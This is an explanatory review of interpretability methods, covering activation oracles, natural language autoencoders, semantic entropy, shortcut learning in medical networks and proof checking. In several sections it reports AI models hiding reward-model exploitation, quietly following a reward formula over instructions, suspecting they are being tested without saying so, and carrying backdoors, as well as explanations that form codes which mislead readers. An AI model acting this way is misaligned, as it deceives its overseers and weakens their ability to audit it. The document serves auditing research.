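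This requires more than a list of active features. Features for "door" and "locked" could both be active whether a model believes that the door is locked, has the goal of locking it, or is writing a story about a locked door. To test a thought log, a researcher could put a model that controls a robot into each of these three situations and check whether the log distinguishes them. Intervening to change the belief to "the door is unlocked" should make the model stop looking for a key, while removing the goal of locking the door should make it leave an unlocked door alone.

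*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes four standards for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The standards apply to an internal representation from which a researcher reads how strongly the model believes a statement.

For accuracy, the readings should mostly be right on questions whose answers the model can be expected to know. An experiment should use well-known statements with reliable labels, because a wrong reading on an obscure statement could reflect a false belief that the model really holds. For example, if a method reports that a model is 90% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, either the model has a false belief or the method has misread it.

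Readings are coherent if they fit together. If the reading for "the bridge is open" is 0.8, the reading for "the bridge is not open" should be about 0.2, and the reading for "the bridge is open and the road is dry" can't be higher than 0.8. A researcher can check this without knowing whether the bridge is open, so the test also works on questions that nobody can answer. But as with the truth probes, a representation of popular belief could pass the test, and so could a representation of what is true in a novel.

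Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects. A researcher might fit a probe on geography and chemistry, then test it unchanged on sport, arithmetic and facts that appear only in the prompt. If every subject needs its own probe, the researcher may have found separate correlates instead of one representation of belief.

The last standard, use, calls for an intervention. Suppose the reading for "the museum is closed on Mondays" is high. If the researcher lowers it and asks for a plan for the week, the model should become more likely to schedule a Monday visit. Asking only whether the museum is closed on Mondays would be a weaker test, because an intervention that just made the word "no" more likely would pass it. The same test can help with Sydney. If the model also sends someone to Sydney to find the Australian parliament, and lowering the reading changes that answer, the mistake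 is probably the model's.

The standards have much in common with Davidson's and Lewis's constraints. Accuracy resembles charity, and use connects beliefs with actions. But Herrmann and Levinstein look for a particular representation inside the model, while an interpretationist doesn't need one. A model might answer and plan consistently as if the museum were closed on Mondays, even if no single internal state passed all four tests. For an interpretationist, the model could still believe that the museum is closed. The vehicle of the belief would be the system as a whole, and a probe would be no help if the model's answers didn't reflect what it believed.

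## Can a model be trained to say what an activation means?

A log of a model's beliefs and goals would have to consist of sentences, which probes and sparse autoencoders don't produce. Several groups have therefore trained language models to take in another model's activations and describe them in words.

A verbaliser is a model trained to say what an activation means. Its descriptions are easy to read and therefore easy to believe, but they can include confabulations, which are claims that nothing in the input or the activation supports.

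### Training on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. To train one, researchers need activations they already know something about, and the easiest way to get them is to control the text. For example, they can instruct a model to mention quantum mechanics in its next reply, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer a question about the reply from the activations alone. In the unreviewed preprint *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added classification tasks and practice at predicting the words around an activation. Oracles with more varied training did better on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

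Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also a preprint, explain how an activation gets into a model that normally reads words. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders, followed by the question. At an early layer, the program takes the oracle's own state r at a placeholder and adds the target model's activation h to it:

r′ = r + s‖r‖ (h / ‖h‖)

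Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, and s is usually 1. If r is (0, 10) and h is (3, 4), which has length 5, then r′ is (0, 10) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 18). The formula keeps only the direction of h and scales it to a strength the oracle can handle.

The cleanest test is a guessing game. Researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it. They record the model's activations while it responds to a prompt like "Hint me", then ask the oracle for the word. An oracle that received no activations would get the same input each time, so with 20 possible words it could be right at most 5% of the time. The four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested were right between 22% and 43% of the time when they answered in their own words, so they must have got some information from the activations.

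In most other tests, the answer can be inferred from the text alone. The workshop paper *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that. Suppose a user writes about night shifts on a hospital ward, and the oracle answers that the user is probably a nurse. The target model may have inferred this, or the oracle may have inferred it from its own knowledge of hospitals. Dingeto cites 2025 work by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and others which found that many of the usual tasks can be solved without the target model's activations. A useful control is therefore a model that receives the text but no activations. If it does as well as the oracle, the test provides little evidence about what the activations contain.

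### Confidence and blind spots

Oracles tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 doesn't help. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues got better estimates by asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, while the repeated answers gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

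When Torrielli and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the oracle assigned to the 20 candidate words, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. The oracles' probabilities therefore contained information that was missing from their free answers. But an auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't have a list of candidates that is sure to include the right one.

An oracle's failure to mention something is also hard to interpret. In another preprint, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, which made the oracles worse at finding that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The word could still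 be decoded inside these oracles, so they had received the information but learned not to report it.

The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment covered only five words and one 8-billion-parameter model. Still, it shows that an auditor can't treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

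### From numbers to English and back

Oracle training needs questions with known answers, and nobody has those for the most interesting activations. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May 2026 without peer review, train one as follows:

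1. Record an activation h from one layer of the target model and scale it to length 1.
2. Put h in place of one word in the prompt of the verbaliser, a copy of the target model. The verbaliser writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only this description to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. It outputs ĥ, an estimate of h.
4. Calculate the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².
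5. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce this distance.
6. Adjust the verbaliser's weights by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to a small distance more probable.

If the verbaliser starts as a plain copy of the target model, it writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The verbaliser and the reconstructor therefore both get a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text excerpts and summarises what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to what it learned in the warm start.

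In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. A description can score well without being readable or true. The descriptions read like thoughts at least partly because the verbaliser's first examples were Claude's guesses about a model's thoughts.

The usual measure of success, as for sparse autoencoders, is the fraction of variance explained:

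FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared distance of 0.5, and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After full training on three Claude models, the figure was 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how much one could learn from the descriptions alone. Scores improved during training on all five tests, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so the descriptions already contained most of the useful information after the warm start. The researchers point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests.

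### What Anthropic found with it

The most convincing result involved a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote anything in it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so they didn't have to rely on the descriptions as evidence.

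Edited descriptions can also change what a model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5.

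Another experiment shows how a description can draw on information in the verbaliser's own weights. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder could work out what the model was doing without seeing any training data, and some descriptions even named the Oxford study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of this model, so its own weights also contained information about the study. This may not matter to an auditor, since the verbaliser got that information only from the model being audited. But a description that names the study doesn't prove that the activation carried that information.

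The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a particular set of royal annals. Claims were correct more often when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes. They still prefer the descriptions to oracle answers in one respect, because an oracle can make up a plausible answer based on the question. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points.

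### Why a good reconstruction can contain falsehoods

The verbaliser could get an excellent score by copying out the original text, which would explain nothing about the activation. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's early layers, so it would process the copied text much as the target model did and produce nearly the same activation. The limit of about 500 words or word fragments prevents this for long texts, although the verbaliser does sometimes quote whole sentences.

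*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a preprint by two philosophers, describes the general problem with the method. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the reconstruction would be just as good even if the second part were false or missing.

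A false claim can even help the reconstruction. A reconstructor given the name of the Korean annals will produce an activation suited to Korean history, which is roughly right. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true ones damaged the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

Conversely, true information can earn no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, gives an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With no description, the reconstructor might guess (1, 0). Its squared distances from the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2, and no other guess of length 1 does better. If the real activation is (1, 0),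 the description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But the squared distances from (1, 0) to the remaining two are 0 and 4, which still average 2. Guessing (0, 1) does no better, because its squared distance from each is 2.

In general, if μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest expected loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is (0, 0) with or without the word "horizontal". The word halves the number of possibilities, but training does not reward the verbaliser for writing it.

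Lek and colleagues propose a remedy called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy point lies about halfway between "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" now rules out "up", so the estimate moves towards "right", the correct answer, and the verbaliser is rewarded. In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, while confabulation grew less than with the standard method. But the new score still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, so false claims that help can remain.

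### How often the claims are wrong

Lek and colleagues tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. To measure confabulation, they had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the source text. A second judge saw only the description and answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text (%) |
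|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 |

A description can get the general content of a text right while getting details wrong, so these results conflict less than they seem to. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it offered three wrong names. A reader could still tell that the passage was about a person and written in the present tense.

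"Unsupported" in the last column means that the source text doesn't state or imply the claim. A correct claim about what the model expected to come next could therefore count as unsupported, so the column doesn't measure how often claims are false.

Lek and colleagues also retrained the method on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the confabulation rate stayed flat. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Neither study found that better reconstruction makes the claims more accurate.

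### Finding the right activation and the right account

A description can identify an activation very well and still be nearly useless for deciding what is true of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), an unreviewed draft, tests both uses on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor, standing in for a human reader, turns each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation is closest to the real one is chosen.

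The first test compared the verbaliser's account of a conversation with its accounts of eight other conversations. Over 40 conversations, the right account won all 320 comparisons. The second test compared the original account with copies in which another model had changed a single claim, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 73%, so this result could be due to chance.

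The reconstructor responded much more to wording than to truth. On average, changing one claim increased its error by 0.06 degrees, while light rewording without changing any claims increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting an account of a different conversation increased the error by almost 24 degrees.

A weakness of this experiment is that it assumes the original description is true, yet Lek and colleagues found that most claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder had no support in the text. If the text was about patents but the description said "trademark", changing that word to "copyright" replaces one falsehood with another, and even a perfect judge might do no better than chance. Some of the poor result may therefore come from false originals. That would still be a fault in the descriptions, but a different one from the problem Denamganaï describes.

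In a preprint, Dingeto avoids this assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general subject.

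### Private codes

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could also develop their own code. If the verbaliser wrote "mirror" whenever a story involved a lamp, the reconstructor would learn to map "mirror" to the activation for a lamp. The score would be excellent, but the text would mislead a human reader.

Dingeto found such codes in small artificial worlds where he knew the true content of every activation. They appeared in all five runs with standard training. To detect them, he gave the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The share stayed high for true claims, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall.

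The large released models show little sign of this so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions, the rewording typically did 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description of a different conversation. But about one rewording in twenty did much more damage, and nobody could have predicted which ones by reading them.

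### Training the target model instead

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims on which the reconstruction depends, but it learned to rearrange its sentences instead of making more such claims. His remedy is to train the target model. During training, he attaches simple linear predictors to one layer and has them predict chosen facts about the text, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. The model then minimises

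total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictor loss

where w sets how much the predictors matter. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

In the artificial worlds, new verbalisers trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were more mixed on a real language model, Pythia-160M. Of the words the verbaliser reported from the text, 44% had occurred there, compared with 6% without the extra training. A separate probe worked better, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, up from 82.3%. It is therefore sensible to have the verbaliser propose claims and to check them with a probe.

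How much the method harms the model's predictions depends on how much one wants to keep readable. With 64 chosen words, prediction loss rose by only about 0.014 bits, which could be noise, but with 512 words it rose by 0.20 to 0.29 bits. Readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, so it can't reveal most of the surprises that people hope to find with verbalisers.

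Even a successful check shows only that the model stores a fact, not that it uses the fact. When Dingeto swapped the activations at the layer in question, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

### The input, the state and the process

Denamganaï separates three kinds of claim that descriptions often mix. "The user is asking about trademarks" is a claim about the input, which anyone can check by reading the conversation. "This activation carries the information that the user is asking about trademarks" is a claim about the state. It can be false even when the first claim is true, because an activation may not keep every detail of the text. "The model is planning to avoid the question" is a claim about the process, and reading the conversation isn't enough to determine whether it is true.

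Most of the error rates above are for claims about the input, which are the easiest to check and the ones an auditor least needs a verbaliser for. Dingeto's probes test claims about the state, but only for the facts he chose. Claims about the process matter most to people, but so far the evidence for them comes from individual cases.

In one of these cases, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had computed the answer beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output.

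In another case, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd answers, so it probably affected something before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief, because a representation of the instructions would respond the same way. The effect was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

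Suspicion is even harder to test for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. They took descriptions of its activations at 50 random points in each response and looked for signs of suspicion. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs for more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

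Nobody can directly check what the model suspected, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. Signs of suspicion tended to become rarer when they rewrote test questions to look like everyday requests. For example, they turned a formal chemistry problem into a message from someone puzzled by a lab result. But as Šekrst and Geld object, a state that represents artificial-looking prompts or exam formatting would change in the same way.

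Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also computed a direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this direction made the signs more common, so the verbaliser responds to something closer to the idea of a test than to formatting. But the state in an ordinary evaluation may be a different one that the verbaliser describes in the same words. A further test, suggested by the use standard for beliefs, is to remove that state and see whether the model starts to act as it does with real users.

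### What a model is ready to put into words

A verbaliser may be unable to express some of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, published by Anthropic in July 2026) looks for the representations that a model can report. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, which, according to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), measures an activation's causal effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If a small push in some direction makes the word "rabbit"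 more likely later on, in many different contexts, that direction represents something the model could report as "rabbit", whether or not it writes the word this time.

They call the resulting set of representations the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, from a theory of which brain activity people can report and reason with. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers. The choice of layer mattered for natural language autoencoders too. In the model trained to exploit reward models, descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

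The Jacobian lens has an advantage over a verbaliser because it measures effects inside the model itself, without a second model that could add its own knowledge. But the words a model is ready to produce aren't always words it represents as true, for example when it is about to lie or write the next line of a story.

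## What do a network's outputs mean, and how can that be checked?

A verbaliser's words still have to be interpreted, and so do a network's ordinary outputs, the simplest of which are numbers. A network that sorts brain scans might produce four scores for each scan. The labels for these scores come from a list kept by the network's designers, on which the first three scores stand for kinds of tumour (glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumour) and the fourth for no tumour. If someone loaded the list in the wrong order, the network would compute the same scores, but the doctor's screen would show the wrong diagnosis. Which scans get a high first score depends on the training data, and they may not be the scans that show gliomas.

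### When "tumour" tracks something else

In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026), Duong, Maswita and colleagues audited a public collection of 7,200 brain scans that merges three older collections. They gave a simple classifier only the width, height, aspect ratio and colour format of each image file. It still identified whether a scan showed a tumour with 91.8% accuracy, while answering "tumour" every time would have scored 75%. The scans without tumours had mostly come from a different source. About 99% of them were not 512 by 512 pixels, compared with at most 29% of the tumour scans.

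That result concerns the information in the files and doesn't show that a diagnostic network uses it. Many networks resize every scan first, but resizing doesn't remove every trace of the source. Duong and colleagues also removed the background, the borders and differences in brightness scale. A classifier given only an 8-by-8-pixel thumbnail still chose the right one of the four classes 69.7% of the time, against 25% by chance. Some of this accuracy may reflect real anatomy, since different tumours tend to grow in different places.

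A more direct test is to cover the tumour and run the network again. If the score for glioma stays high, something else in the picture is responsible. This test needs a control too, because the patch still shows the tumour's position, size and outline. Duong and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on the outlines alone, to measure how much they reveal about the tumour type.

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks on scans from the same three sources. Their overall test accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%. All six classified at least 98% of the test scans from one source correctly, but only 80% to 85% of those from another. On 1,675 scans from a separate collection, which its publishers say came from a hospital in Bangladesh, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. The six networks had the same list of labels and nearly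 the same test score, yet their outputs must have tracked partly different things. Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a score, matched experts' outlines of the tumours poorly, so they didn't show what those things were.

The labels can also be wrong. Duong and colleagues found 13 scans labelled "pituitary tumour" that the original collection lists as meningiomas. If a network outputs "pituitary tumour" for one of them, it matches the scan's label but contradicts the original collection. 79% of the test scans also had a copy in the training data, often mirrored or rotated, so a high score could partly mean that a scan resembles a training scan with the same label.

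The related-work survey in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists similar problems elsewhere in medicine, such as networks relying on the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of a scanner, or surgeons' pen marks on skin. A well-known case is collapsed lung (pneumothorax), which doctors often treat with a chest drain. Suppose 90% of X-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung, and 10% of those without one do. A network that outputs 0.9 whenever it detects a drain and 0.1 otherwise is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the condition occurs, but it would be useless for finding untreated patients. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore proposes calibrating the network as if the condition were equally common with and without a drain.

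Creating such a shortcut on purpose helps test a method for detecting it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a skin-cancer classifier whose training images linked a microscope artefact to melanoma. The stronger the link, the more the network relied on the artefact and the higher the artefact's audit score. As a control, the researchers audited the network for a timestamp that appeared in none of its training images. The timestamp's score stayed near zero, even on test sets where the timestamp often accompanied the artefact. A method that measured only correlation would have failed this control.

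### Can a language model's words refer to anything?

Nobody keeps a list that pairs a language model's word "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus thought experiment, gave a general reason to doubt that training on text could make up for the lack of one. They take meaning to be a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually involves things outside language. Text contains only the forms, so they argue that a model trained only on text can't learn the relation.

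As Williams notes, this is strictly an argument about whether a model *understands* expressions. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask instead whether a model's words refer to things, which they might do even if the model doesn't know what they refer to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a man named Luke who knows nothing about Peano except this sentence, which he read in an article and repeats in a text message. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Intuitively, Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

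Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. So his beliefs and experiences can't connect his word "Peano" to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, think the word refers to Peano because its history in Luke's speech community leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still use "elm" to refer to elms.

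A language model's training text has such a history too. If the model belongs to the speech community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that it belongs is mainly that chatbots use language in ordinary ways, and they don't claim to have proved it. They also concede that a model learns from many communities at once, which may leave it indeterminate what some of its words refer to, although they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

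*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) replies that a word's history isn't enough to give it meaning unless the speaker intends to use the word in the same way. Kripke himself pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Intentions also determine which meaning an ambiguous word has on a given occasion. Suppose Sita believes that a flying mammal is stuck in the window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." If the object turns out to be a cricket bat, most people would judge that she said something false, even though her sentence is true when "bat" means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines which reading of its output is correct.

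Part of their case depends on the claim that a model has just one vector for the name "Muhammad", so the name in a message about a customer's credit score might refer to the boxer. This is true, at most, of the vector that enters the first layer. Later layers produce activations that depend on the surrounding text, so these can differ between the boxer and the customer. In the bat example, a researcher could swap the "animal" state for the "cricket" state and check whether the model stops writing about wings. Success would show that something inside the model distinguishes the two readings, but not that the model intends anything.

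On either view, someone checking a model's answer has to settle on an interpretation and compare it with the facts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's outputs by reading them as if a competent speaker had written them. They disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about what is false when the answer is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the model's own sentence can be false, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the meaning the reader gave it is false.

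### Auditing a claim about grounding

An auditor can test more limited claims about grounding without resolving that dispute. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes that the auditor first write down what each expression ought to mean, how to measure departures from that meaning, and which inputs count, and then compare the system with this standard.

The main example is a small agent that moves around a 10-by-10-unit square in response to two-word commands. "RED" and "BLUE" stand for landmarks, and the four compass directions stand for one-unit steps, so "RED WEST" means the point one unit west of the red landmark. The agent learned from rewards on six of the eight possible commands. The other two, "RED WEST" and "BLUE EAST", were new to it. A command succeeds if the agent gets within 0.5 units of the right point.

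| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the parts that turn words into positions belong to the agent, and did it learn them? | Yes |
| Does each single word mean what it should? | Largest error 0.098 |
| Does each command mean what it should? | Seven of eight succeed; largest error 0.580 |
| Does each command combine the agent's own meanings for its two words? | Off by at most 0.062 for trained commands, but by 0.670 for "RED WEST" |
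| How far can a disturbance of size 0.5 to the agent's hidden state move the meaning? | Up to 0.840 |
| Does processing the direction word contribute to success? | Without it, all seven successful commands fail |

The agent fails on "RED WEST" even though it interprets each word almost correctly, with an error of at most 0.098. If it added its own meanings for the two words, the result would be at most 0.196 from the target, well within the limit, so it must be doing something other than adding them. Tests of single words or familiar commands would have missed this.

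The disturbances also show that an average over random samples can underestimate the worst case. When Quigley and Maynard tried 256 random directions, the meaning moved by 0.095 on average, but the worst case was almost nine times that.

In the audit, Quigley and Maynard also ask whether training kept a mechanism *because* it helped the agent succeed, as some theories of content require. Disabling the mechanism in the finished agent can't show this, so they leave the question open and would want evidence such as new training runs with different rewards.

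When an auditor adds something to make a test possible, the result depends partly on that addition. In a second example, Quigley and Maynard used word vectors that a program had learned from text, but supplied their own rule for combining the vectors into phrases. About 41% of the phrases they had held back passed, but that score can't be credited to the vectors alone because it also depends on the rule.

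The audit needs a separate standard for each kind of claim about a language model. A model might do well at judging which sentences follow from which, but badly at identifying which objects in a photograph its words refer to. Even a perfect result would show only that the model agrees with the auditor's standard. Quigley and Maynard leave it to theories of content to determine whether that standard captures what the model's words mean, if they mean anything.

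### Do ten answers have one meaning?

For most questions that people ask a chatbot, nobody has written down the right answer in advance. A cheaper check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the words themselves doesn't work well, because "It opened in 1932" and "The opening was in 1932" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares meanings instead:

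1. Ask the model the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. For each pair of answers, have a language model judge whether the first entails the second and the second entails the first.
3. Put answers that entail each other in the same group.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it.) Suppose someone asks ten times when a bridge opened, and six answers give 1932 in various wordings while four give 1934. Then

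H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If all ten answers had the same meaning, H would be 0. If we had counted ten different wordings as ten different answers, H would have been ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and the model would have looked far less certain than it was.

Entailment has to hold in both directions so that vague answers aren't grouped with more specific ones. "It opened in 1932" entails "It opened in the 1930s", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. "It opened in 1934" also entails the vague answer. If one direction were enough, all three could end up in the same group, even though 1932 and 1934 contradict each other. The judge can also make mistakes. If it wrongly merged the two groups in the bridge example, H would fall from 0.67 to 0.

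Ten samples may also miss an answer that the model gives only occasionally. If the model gives an answer 5% of the time, the chance that none of ten samples contains it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The most serious limitation is that semantic entropy measures agreement, not truth. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and a model kept answering "Warsaw", every answer would fall into one group and H would be 0. A widespread misconception that the model repeated would also go undetected, so a low value is weak evidence that an answer is right. A high value is a good reason to check the answer or reword the question, but it doesn't always mean that the model is unsure of the facts. If someone asks what is in the boot, half the answers might be about footwear and half about a car. The model may be confident about both, and the answers differ because the question is ambiguous.

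### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics seems to allow a better check, because a program can verify a proof. Lean is a language in which people, and now language models, write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can process. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. An accepted proof therefore shows that the formal statement follows from them, even if an unreliable model wrote it.

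But the proof checker never receives the English sentence that the formal statement is supposed to translate. Consider the claim "There is a real number x for which 1/x is zero". This is false in ordinary mathematics, where 1/0 is undefined. Lean's main mathematics library, however, defines 1/0 as 0, so the literal translation is a theorem, proved by taking x = 0. The checker has made no mistake, because the division symbol in Lean has a different meaning from ordinary division when the denominator is zero.

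A translation can also be trivially true. If a theorem is about odd primes but the translator writes "even" by mistake, the formal statement may begin "for every even prime greater than 2". No such prime exists, so the statement is true whatever comes next, and its proof takes a line or two. Changing the order of two phrases can also change the meaning. "Every number has a larger number" is true of the whole numbers, while "some number is larger than every number" is false, although the formal versions contain almost the same symbols.

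Several checks catch different mistakes:

- Lean can confirm that the statement is well formed, which excludes nonsense but not a wrong meaning.
- A second model can translate the formal statement back into English without having read the original. This may fail if it silently corrects the mistake, for example by writing "odd" because the theorem makes sense only for odd primes.
- Someone can produce several translations independently and ask Lean to prove that they are equivalent. This resembles the grouping of sampled answers, with a proof in place of a judge, and it misses a mistake that all the translations share.
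- Someone can try to derive a contradiction from the theorem's assumptions, or test the statement on simple cases with known answers. Success in deriving a contradiction would expose the "even prime" mistake at once.
- An expert can read the statement together with the definitions it relies on. This is the most direct check, but it is slow, and a subtle definition may lie several files away.

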